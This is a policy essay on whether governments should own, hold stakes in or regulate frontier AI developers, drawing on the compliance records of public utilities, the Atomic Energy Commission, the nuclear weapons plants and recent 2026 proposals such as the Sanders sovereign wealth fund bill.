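High-priority violators are facilities that fail, often persistently, to meet the Clean Air Act's core requirements. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or isn't treated as required, and a monitoring violation if it misses samples or reports. All four differences are statistically significant.

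The gap between public and private compliance on air pollution looks larger as a percentage than as a count. If 110 out of 1,000 private plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, about 120 out of 1,000 similar public ones would be. Two other factors mattered much more than ownership. Being a major source of pollution raised the chance of noncompliance by about 4 percentage points, and having been out of compliance the year before raised it by 52 points.

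The water percentages may understate the gap because they express it relative to the average for all utilities. The model's coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 1.6 times as many health violations and 1.7 times as many monitoring violations as an otherwise identical private one, though both counts are small.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies is weaker. Public plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones, a gap of 5 percentage points, but they were almost as likely to face some punitive measure. Public water utilities were about 3 points less likely to face formal enforcement, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro still treat it as support for their theory because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country. That coverage makes the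 count more reliable, but it doesn't rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

Two further checks also gave mixed results. When the researchers added every other large air polluter in the EPA's records, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to comparing very different kinds of facility, which is plausible, since a city incinerator has little in common with a private aluminium smelter. When they separated the results by level of government, public water utilities did worse at every level. The air results did not hold for tribal facilities, or for state facilities on general compliance, perhaps because there were so few of them.

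### Whether tight budgets explain the difference

Studies of drinking water disagree on whether public ownership is worse. In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) studied every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Systems did better where consumers or regulators had more neighbouring systems to compare them with, the effect Shleifer's yardstick scheme relies on. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier study found several differences between public and private systems, and that the two studies' results are broadly consistent after allowing for their different methods.

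Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, examined more than two million violation records. Public utilities committed more health violations than private ones, as Konisky and Teodoro had found, but fewer monitoring violations. The researchers suspect that some private utilities skip a cheap sample to avoid discovering a contaminant that would be expensive to remove. They found that many private utilities had missed a required sample and never submitted it later.

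An AI developer that skipped the biological test would likewise break only a minor rule. A state-owned lab that ran every test and released the model anyway might look worse in official statistics than a private lab that ran none.

In all these comparisons, towns that own their waterworks may differ from towns that don't in ways nobody has measured. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, avoids some of this problem by following municipal systems in four states before and after their sale to private companies, and comparing them with similar systems that stayed public. Sale led to about 1.4 fewer violations. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and one covering immediate threats to health fell by 30%.

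The buyers also brought money. Many American towns had put off replacing old pipes, and the private companies in the study operate under rules that let them earn a return on what they invest. Sorensen Montoya also found that private systems tend to charge more. Some of the improvement may come from higher spending, which a town could have paid for by raising its own prices. Konisky and Teodoro would answer that low spending is one of the effects of public ownership, because the need for political approval keeps the town's prices low.

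For a national AI lab, the cause of the compliance gap between public and private facilities matters more than its size. If public bodies break rules mostly because they are short of money, a lab with billions of dollars and the president's support should do better than a small town's waterworks, but it should do worse if the cause is political protection. The data contain few comparable organisations, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants belonged to the federal government. Konisky and Teodoro also assume that the regulator knows whether each facility has complied, which is more realistic for sulphur emissions than for a safety team's judgement.

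### When one federal agency confronts another

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a closer comparison because it is a large federal power company that is popular with members of Congress from its region. In the 1970s it was building the Tellico Dam, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the Endangered Species Act forbade the authority to finish the dam. The following year Congress exempted the dam, and the authority completed it. A private company could also have lobbied for an exemption, but it would probably have had more trouble getting one.

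The authority also resisted clean air and clean water rules. In 1999 the EPA ordered it to correct alleged violations at its coal plants. The authority fought the order, and an appeals court held in 2003 that the EPA would have to prove its case at trial. They settled in 2011, when the authority agreed to close 18 coal units, spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and pay a $10 million penalty. The EPA changed how a large public enterprise behaved, but it took about twelve years. The authority was not an unusually dirty producer. According to *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), its large plants emitted 4.3% of the country's sulphur dioxide in the late 1990s and it generated 4.3% of the electricity.

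The EPA could go to court against the authority because the authority has its own lawyers. The Justice Department represents ordinary federal departments, and since the Reagan administration it has refused to let one sue another because, it reasons, the president is in charge of both and should settle their disputes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government could sue one of its own agencies, but an agency can't make use of that ruling if the Justice Department won't file its case.

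Davies and Probst point out that this policy should also help the EPA in one way, because it keeps departments from challenging the EPA's administrative orders in court. But some officials told them that in practice the EPA was "toothless" because it had no final sanction. Regulators' attitudes may also matter, since several federal officials referred to other agencies as "we" or "us" in interviews.

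Members of Congress can intervene directly when a government facility is penalised. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska was angry about an environmental penalty against an Army base in his state. He added a provision to the next year's defence budget that barred the Pentagon from paying environmental penalties unless Congress specifically approved them. President Clinton objected but signed the budget because the armed forces needed the money.

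A regulator could meet similar resistance from a state-owned lab in the ambiguous biological case. Suppose the lab belonged to the Department of War and the Commerce Department regulated it. If Commerce wanted two more months of testing and the lab refused, Commerce couldn't sue. The dispute would go to the White House, where the president might have promised the model to the armed forces by a certain date. If Congress set up the lab as a separate corporation, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a regulator could take the lab to court. But the lab's lawyers could then spend years contesting each order, and a model can be out of date within months.

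### The Atomic Energy Commission

Wilson and Rachal's problem is worse when the regulator is also responsible for the success of what it regulates. The best-documented American case is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on atomic energy. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: to make nuclear weapons, to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. Walker (2000), in the official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, describes these jobs as in many respects both inseparable and incompatible.

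Officials were more worried about the Soviet Union getting ahead than about the supply of electricity, which the country didn't urgently need. In 1953 one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Many of the arguments for moving quickly on AI are similar.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The day after Strauss spoke, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of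 the report, and offered one to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it confidential.

On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The company had to resolve the safety doubts before it could operate the reactor. It later received its operating licence, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted without harming the public.

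Walker doesn't think the commissioners were indifferent to safety. He explains that safety questions were matters of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that someone would answer them than that someone would build the reactors. Managers of a state-owned lab would face the same temptation. They could see whether a model had launched on time, but might never learn whether another two months of testing would have found anything.

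### Reforms inside the commission

In its first reform, in 1957, Congress made the expert panel permanent and required that its reports on licence applications be published and that a public hearing be held on each reactor. This made it harder for the AEC to hide its advisers' doubts. But the commissioners could still overrule the advisers and were still responsible for the industry's growth. The Joint Committee's staff had advised against separate agencies, mainly because it would be hard to recruit enough qualified people for an agency that only regulated.

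The AEC later separated the two functions internally. In 1961 it put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. They still reported to the same commissioners, who also controlled the research budget.

That budget became important in the late 1960s, as companies ordered much larger reactors. Experts realised that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the building meant to contain it. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested properly. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to developing breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Its own regulators and expert panel complained, without success. The regulators were also overworked, because their caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970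 while their staff grew by about 50%.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe in small-scale experiments, and about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep informed. The AEC was under pressure to license reactors faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

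In June 1971 the AEC published temporary cooling standards before its task force on the problem had finished its work. Critics objected, as did some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, but led to only small, though important, changes in the standards. In Walker's judgement, the AEC's haste strengthened critics' claim that it was too determined to promote nuclear power to pay attention to safety. He adds that the public controversies tended to obscure the fact that AEC regulators often imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes.

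### What the 1974 split changed

By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, though not all for the same reasons. Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly because he hoped it would license reactors faster. President Ford signed the law separating the two roles on 11 October 1974. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a new development agency took over most of the Atomic Energy Commission's other work (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

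Unlike the AEC, the new regulator did not have to make the industry grow, and its leaders could not take money from safety research to build a breeder reactor. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unanswered safety questions. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced its work. The split removed only one reason for leniency, because a separate agency can also come to favour the industry it regulates.

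It also left out the nuclear weapons plants. These went to the development agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The same department set the plants' production targets, wrote most of their nuclear safety rules, and checked whether they complied.

### The weapons plants

The weapons plants resemble a national AI lab more closely than a waterworks does. They were secret, well funded and important in a contest with a rival power. Private contractors ran them day to day, but the government owned them and decided what they made.

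The department argued for years that its special status under atomic energy law exempted the plants from the main federal law on hazardous waste. In 1983 it released a 1977 internal report showing that its Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had lost or couldn't account for more than two million pounds of mercury. A federal court ruled in 1984 that the waste law applied there. Around 2000, an EPA official told Davies and Probst that the Energy and Defense departments had routinely refused to accept that the law applied to them ten or fifteen years earlier, but had mostly stopped.

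In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge the Department of Energy, which owned the plant and had supervised Rockwell's work.

Davies and Probst consider the contamination at the former weapons sites worse in risk, scale and cost than any other hazardous waste problem in the country. A federal group estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the department's sites would cost $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years. Self-regulation explains only part of this, because much of the waste dates from before modern environmental law, when private factories also polluted freely. But secrecy and the lack of an outside regulator allowed the practices to continue for longer. Davies and Probst blame the cleanup's problems mainly on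 poor management, staffing and accountability rather than a lack of money, and doubt that any budget would be enough until the department fixed them. This counts against the idea that a well-funded national lab would automatically be safe.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme designs and operates reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers and largely regulates itself, yet it reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Its director, an experienced engineer or naval officer, serves for eight years, and outside experts review new designs. Its crews also live beside the reactors, which gives the programme a reason for caution that a ministry might lack. It has spent decades improving a small number of similar machines, whereas an AI lab builds something new every few months.

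### A safety board that can only advise

Congressional auditors had been calling for independent oversight of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants since the early 1980s. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the department's production reactors and found that it relied heavily on its contractors to identify safety problems, because its own staff had less technical expertise. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

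The board can enter the plants, demand documents, hold hearings and send recommendations to the Energy Secretary. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation and must explain a rejection publicly. If the danger is severe or imminent, the board also writes to the president. But it can't fine anyone, issue binding orders or close a plant, because Congress didn't want an outside body to be able to interrupt nuclear weapons production.

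The board gave the public and Congress a source of technical information independent of the department, and the department has accepted most of the board's recommendations. But the department remained in charge. In 1995, an advisory committee proposed that outside regulators take over nearly all safety regulation at the department's nuclear sites. The department tried this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a few sites but dropped the idea in 1999.

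For about a year and a half, the department even helped to decide what the board inspecting it could see. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited which sites the board could oversee and allowed officials to withhold documents about decisions they hadn't yet made. Congress restored the board's access by law at the end of 2019.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is to have one part of government own the firm and another regulate the market. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends this in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024. It also recommends that the owner set broad objectives and leave daily management to the firm's managers and board. The firm should obey the same laws as private competitors, have independent outside auditors and publish accounts as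 detailed as those of a listed company.

These guidelines would suit a state-owned lab that sold chatbots to the public. They aren't binding, and they generally aren't intended for bodies whose main purpose is to carry out public policy, which would probably include a military AI project. They also conflict with one of the main arguments for ownership, that a minister can order more testing immediately. A minister who followed the OECD's advice would leave that decision to the lab's board or the regulator.

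Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest remedies for the political causes of noncompliance, including subsidies for agencies that comply, stronger political leadership and different incentives for regulators. The subsidy could work well for a lab. In the earlier example, the head of the lab skipped a $20 million test partly because she would have had to request the money. If the legislature had already set aside $20 million for that test alone, skipping it would save her nothing, and even a small chance of a penalty would be enough to make her run it. But she might still skip it to launch on time.

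Fining a government-owned lab would do little because the treasury could refund the fine, but the government could penalize managers instead. For example, it could bar a manager who hid a failed test from running any publicly funded project again, which the treasury couldn't undo with money. This would also give managers more reason to avoid looking for problems, so the penalty would have to cover skipping a required test as well as not reporting its result.

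### Binding a secret project

A secret lab would escape most of these remedies unless the law gave its inspectors unusual powers. They would need security clearances and a right to enter without the lab's permission. In classified work, officials normally see only what someone has decided they need to know. If the lab's owner makes that decision, it can shut out an inspector without formally refusing her. Congress would have to state in the law that inspectors need to see everything relevant to safety, including training logs and test results, and allow them to run their own tests on the model.

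Inspectors would also need enough expertise to use that access. The most qualified people might already work for the lab, and the Joint Committee's staff expected recruitment to be the main difficulty in splitting the AEC. One solution is for the same inspectorate to cover both private developers and the state-owned lab. Its staff could then compare the secret project with several other labs, as Wallsten and Kosec's results suggest they should, but they would have to avoid passing secrets between them.

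An advisory board like the one for the weapons plants would be too slow. In the biological case, the lab plans to release its model in three weeks, but the Energy Secretary has 45 days just to answer a recommendation. The law could instead forbid the lab to deploy a model, even inside the government, until the inspectors had approved it. The lab would then have to apply early enough to get a decision before its planned release, as a private developer has to under a licence.

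The weapons board gets much of its influence from publicity, since the Secretary has to defend rejecting its advice to voters and journalists. On a secret project, only people with clearances could hear that defense. A congressional committee could take the public's place, but the AEC's history shows two ways this can fail. The AEC withheld the cooling tests from the Joint Committee despite its legal duty to report. The committee had also pressed the AEC to develop nuclear power faster, so it wasn't a neutral judge of how much safety work to do. Inspectors would therefore need the right to report directly to Congress without the owner's approval, preferably to more than one committee.

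The president would probably insist on being able to overrule the inspectors in a war or other emergency. A law could allow this if he signed a written order naming the model and the objection he was overruling, and if the inspectors could send their own account to Congress the same day. He could still deploy a dangerous model, but he couldn't later claim he hadn't been warned.

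## Partial stakes, public labs and other arrangements between regulation and full ownership

Giving the state more power over frontier developers may reduce the harm that companies do but increase the harm that officials can do, because a president who controls a lab can use its models as well as restrain them. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) offers a way to weigh these two harms against each other. Its framework can also include arrangements between a regulated private developer and a state-owned lab.

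They call harm done by private parties "disorder", which includes theft, fraud, monopoly pricing and wrongful injury. They call harm done by the state and its agents "dictatorship", even in democracies. This includes confiscation and quieter abuses, such as regulators helping established firms keep out rivals.

They rank four ways of controlling business, from the one that gives the state the least power to the one that gives it the most. Under market discipline, firms behave well to protect their reputations. Under litigation, victims sue and a judge decides. Under regulation, officials write specific rules, inspect firms and punish breaches. Under state ownership, the government takes complete control of the activity. These can overlap, as when victims sue under a regulator's rule. They expect each step towards ownership to reduce harm by private firms and increase the risk of abuse by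 the state.

Djankov and colleagues plot losses from state abuse on the horizontal axis and losses from private harm on the vertical axis. The best available combinations form a curve they call the institutional possibility frontier. Where the curve is steep, a little more state power prevents a lot of private harm, so it is worth adding. The best point is where a little more state power would add one dollar of losses from abuse for each dollar of private harm it prevents.

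The table illustrates this with hypothetical losses, in billions of dollars a year.

| Way of controlling developers | Private harm | State abuse | Total | Total if private harm triples | Total if both triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 100 | 2 | 102 | 302 | 306 |
| Litigation | 60 | 8 | 68 | 188 | 204 |
| Regulation | 30 | 20 | 50 | 110 | 150 |
| State ownership | 20 | 45 | 65 | 105 | 195 |

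Under the initial assumptions, regulation is best, because ownership would prevent another $10 billion of private harm but add $25 billion of harm from government abuse. If the technology became three times as dangerous in private hands, ownership would be slightly better, because it would prevent another $30 billion of private harm and still add only $25 billion from abuse. But if an abusive government could also do three times as much damage with the technology, ownership would add $75 billion of harm from abuse, and regulation would be best again.

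How far the whole curve lies from the origin matters less for this choice. Djankov and colleagues suggest that Sweden could get decent results from either laissez-faire or socialism, while property in Albania would be insecure under any policy.

### What decides the slope for frontier AI

Litigation and market discipline are weak protection against an AI catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and most of the victims would never have been its customers. Djankov and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the United States after the Civil War. Railroads and other large firms injured workers and passengers, then defeated them in court with better lawyers or bribes. More state control became worth its drawbacks, but it mostly took the form of regulation.

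They think ownership may be the only remedy when neither competition nor regulation can control a monopoly, when quality is essential but regulation can't assure it, or when public safety is in jeopardy. Their examples are prisons, the police and the armed forces. Prisoners have traditionally had few legal rights, so they couldn't rely on markets, courts or even regulators to protect them.

Frontier AI fits the description of unassured quality better than that of monopoly, since rivals are only months behind the leaders. A regulator can check whether a lab ran its safety tests, but not easily whether it looked hard enough for problems. Still, Djankov and colleagues argue that the poor record of state-owned firms limits the case for ownership even where private harm is serious.

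They also expect the slope to be steeper where government is effective and transparent and the press is free, because these conditions restrain abuse. A secret military lab would lose much of that protection even in a country with a free press. The same country might therefore have a good case for owning a lab that sells chatbots but a poor case for owning a secret military one.

A capable model could also make abuse easier by reducing the number of people it requires. Mass surveillance once needed thousands of people to listen and read, and some of them might have refused or talked to a journalist. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War insisted on removing a contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans. That doesn't show that the department was planning any surveillance, but if it had owned the lab, it would not have needed the company's agreement. In *Government Ownership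 Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry that even a partial stake could give officials access to users' data that they could not otherwise obtain.

All this assumes that ownership reduces accidents, and the American nuclear weapons plants suggest that it may not. If a state-owned lab were no safer than a regulated one, ownership would add a risk of abuse without reducing accidents. It would then lie off the frontier, like the price controls that Djankov and colleagues mention, which can encourage both favouritism by officials and bribery by firms.

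### Seven mixed arrangements

Most recent proposals for frontier AI fall between regulation and ownership. The table compares seven arrangements, though for some the answers depend on terms that nobody has written yet.

| Arrangement | Who holds residual control | Who sees inside | Who pays for harm | Who regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Private owners | Managers; the state sees what other shareholders see | The company, up to its assets | The government that holds the shares |
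| 50% stake | Both sides, or the state if other shareholders are scattered | Managers and the state's directors | The company, up to its assets | The same government, through another office |
| Share with veto rights | Private owners, except on listed decisions | Managers, and officials where the terms allow | The company, up to its assets | The government that holds the veto |
| Government-owned lab run by a contractor | Government | The contractor, and officials who ask | Mostly taxpayers | Often the owner itself |
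| Public lab beside private ones | Government in its lab, private owners in theirs | Officials in the public lab, inspectors in the others | Taxpayers for one, companies for the others | Ideally one separate agency for all |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies, by agreement | The partners, as agreed | Whoever the agreement names | National regulators, perhaps with an international agency |
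| Soft nationalisation | Private owners, under official pressure | Managers; officials see what they can demand | The company, unless it shares the government's immunity | Departments that may also be customers |

### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take shares in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it was already due to give the company under the CHIPS Act. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* reports that the government put in $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10%. The deal gave it no board seat and no part in running the company, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and President Trump said he "should have asked for more" (Malay Mail, 2026).

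The US government has since taken stakes in other companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the government now holds equity, and describes the stakes as attempts to gain control with no exit strategy.

Trump first spoke of extending the idea to AI developers in June, when he said he wanted to give the public "pieces" of the companies so that it "essentially becomes a partner". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed this to an interest in profit rather than populism. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) recounts a July report in the Financial Times that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US fund.

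Nothing had come of this by the autumn. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake. Trump repeated his opposition to regulating AI in the same interview, so he evidently doesn't see a stake as a way to make developers more cautious.

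A stake on Intel's terms, with 10% of the shares and no board seat, wouldn't do that anyway. In the case of the ambiguous biological test, the government would learn of the model's release when everyone else did.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would make each large AI company transfer half its equity to a public fund. Sanders wants the stake to bring control as well as money. The act would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business.

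The fund would receive newly created shares. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the fund, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to employees, it would also have to issue an equal number to the fund.

That matching rule would make it expensive to raise money. If a developer sold $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, private investors would provide the whole $10 billion, but half of the data centre's value would go to the fund. The existing shareholders would gain only if the data centre were worth more than $20 billion. Spending past profits would avoid the problem, because the fund would bear half the cost, but many AI companies have no profits to spend. The bill might therefore slow the race to train larger models,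 but it would equally discourage developers from raising money for better security.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says one seat is for AI safety expertise, but the bill's text would accept experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

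A 50% stake in an AI lab could give the state more than half the control. If the lab is a listed company and the other half belongs to many investors who vote only 80% of their shares, the state has 50 votes against at most 40, and the lab would effectively be state-owned. If a founder and a few allies held the other half and always voted together, the two sides might instead share the board equally and deadlock.

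If the board deadlocked over the ambiguous biological test, the outcome would depend on whether a release needed its approval. If the managers could release a model on their own authority, a tied vote on a two-month delay would fail and the release would go ahead. A tie would block the release if the company's rules required the board to approve each one. This rule could matter as much for safety as the size of the stake.

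The bill would protect the fund's representatives from being sued for putting public safety ahead of profit. But it would also bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate the "competitive conduct" of rival companies, which could hinder safety. If the commissioners wanted two developers to delay their next models by six weeks, because neither would wait alone, a court might well see that as coordinating competitors. The American Action Forum worries, on the contrary, that representatives with the same goals on every board would coordinate despite the clause.

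Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin's argument that the bill would violate the Fifth Amendment by taking property without paying for it. Sanders's office values the fund at about $7 trillion, so if the courts agreed with Somin, the government would have to pay roughly that much for the shares. However, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders introduced it without a co-sponsor, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action by August.

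### A shareholder that writes the rules

Some critics who share the senator's aims think government shareholding would undermine those aims. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a government with shares in AI companies would gain from removing regulation, suppressing competition and promoting uses of AI whether or not they were responsible. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they say, the fund's managers would support its sales as zealously as any private investor.

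The strength of this conflict depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $10 billion in profit and spare the public $11 billion of expected harm. The rule is worth having. But the harm is uncertain and might come after the official in charge has left office, so she counts it at half, or $5.5 billion. She weighs that against whatever the Treasury would lose.

| State's stake | Lost tax at 21% ($ billion) | Lost share of after-tax profit ($ billion) | Total loss to the Treasury ($ billion) | Does she adopt the rule? |
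|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 5% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.95 | 6.05 | No |

A 5% stake hardly changes the official's incentives, but a 50% stake makes her reject a good rule. An official who gave the harm its full weight would adopt the rule in every row. The danger therefore comes from combining a large stake with officials who already undervalue safety.

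Sanders and Schneier's main evidence is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those companies don't seem to have become greener as a result, and the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. Sanders and Schneier make the same complaint about American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns outweighs any wish to serve the public interest. But Norway also taxes oil production heavily and owns two-thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company, so it would depend on oil even if the fund sold all its oil shares.

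That also weakens the case for their alternative, which is to tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use. A government that relied on such a tax would also lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the use of AI. But the tax would at least fall on all companies alike, and would give officials no reason to prefer one developer to its rivals.

Huddleston and DeHaven worry most about favouritism. A procurement office might choose a company because the government owned part of it, and a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the company's value. They doubt that a "voluntary" stake would be voluntary, since an AI company needs contracts and approvals from the federal government asking for shares. They also compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, and ask what would have happened if the government had backed the early leaders.

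The R Street Institute makes a similar argument about capture, quoting the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. Kahn was describing regulators of private utilities, so his warning applies to regulation as much as to ownership. A government stake would give regulators one more reason to favour the companies they already depend on.

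The senator's bill addresses part of the conflict by putting the shares under a separate commission, making solvency only one of five goals and forbidding the fund to rescue a failing company. But Congress would still face the conflict. The fund would make 5% of its value available each year, or about $350 billion, enough for the roughly $1,000 per person that the senator promises. He says the money would come from dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Members of Congress whose voters expected a $1,000 payment would hesitate to support a rule that reduced it.

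### Sharing wealth is a separate aim

The senator wants the public to share the wealth that AI creates and to be able to stop harmful projects. Neither aim requires the other. Non-voting shares would pay the same dividends without giving the public any say over releases, and a veto over releases would work just as well if the public received no dividends.

Much of the industry's support is for sharing wealth. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Dario Amodei has suggested taxes to pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Industry advocates of a public stake have discussed 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). Hajdari reports that Altman met the senator in June and supported the general principle but not a 50% stake. The senator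 told Roll Call that he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

Wealth-sharing may make safety rules harder to pass. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect to gain more from favourable policies in return. People who receive AI dividends might also be less willing to restrict the companies that pay them.

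A stake would also be a poor way to compensate victims. A disaster caused by a leading model would probably reduce the value of the whole industry, including the fund's holdings, just when victims needed the money.

### Vetoes without shares

A government that cares only about control could ask for a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions and little or no claim on profits. The Trump administration acquired one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. For an AI developer, the veto might cover releasing a model above some level of capability, moving its weights abroad or closing the company's safety team.

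Such a veto gives officials much the same power as a licence, but only over the decisions listed in its terms. It is also negotiated with one company rather than set by a general law. Its terms may not specify the grounds for a refusal or give the company a right to a hearing.

According to the R Street Institute, the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That decision was about jobs, and a president with a veto over an AI developer's plans could similarly use it to protect a data centre in an important state. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the veto to decisions with a documented effect on safety.

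### Labs that the government owns and others run

Private contractors run all but one of the US Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories. For AI, this arrangement would give the government residual control while letting the contractor pay researchers more than civil servants earn. The government could also replace the contractor when its contract ended. But the contractor would know the models best, and it would have less to fear from an accident if the government promised to cover its legal costs. The government also hired contractors to run its weapons plants, and it failed to supervise them.

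Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose an arrangement modelled partly on the national labs. In August, after some AI-related share prices fell, they argued that the two companies might never be sustainably profitable, because their models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with similar ones that rivals give away. If investors gave up on the companies, the government would take them over and split each in two. A public agency would develop the models, and something like a local water or electricity utility would run the computers.

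They expect the public to benefit from models that are open to scrutiny, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. They also expect the labs to stop racing each other to train ever larger models, and to aim to make AI useful instead of trying to replace people with it. Ending that race is probably the most valuable of these changes for safety, because it would remove a reason to skip two months of testing. But only these two companies would leave the race, and the government might want its own labs to beat Google, Meta and the Chinese developers.

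The plan is consistent with the same writers' objection to shareholding, because a public agency has no share price to protect. It would also be much cheaper than buying successful companies and might avoid most of the legal fight over compensation. Its weakness is in keeping staff. Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. A failing lab would already be losing people, and the first to leave might include the few who could interpret an ambiguous safety test.

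Their condition has not been met, since both companies are still operating and releasing models.

### A public lab beside private ones

In their June essay, Sanders and Schneier preferred what they call an AI Public Option. A government would build its own models and leave private developers in business, but companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers. Switzerland has done something like this with Apertus, a language model that its public universities built on public supercomputers. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best American models on performance, but they consider it far better on transparency and respect for copyright.

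The main objection is that a public lab couldn't keep up with private developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. The government would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against some of the richest companies in history, and politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. He also expects whoever is in power to influence which sources the model relies on.

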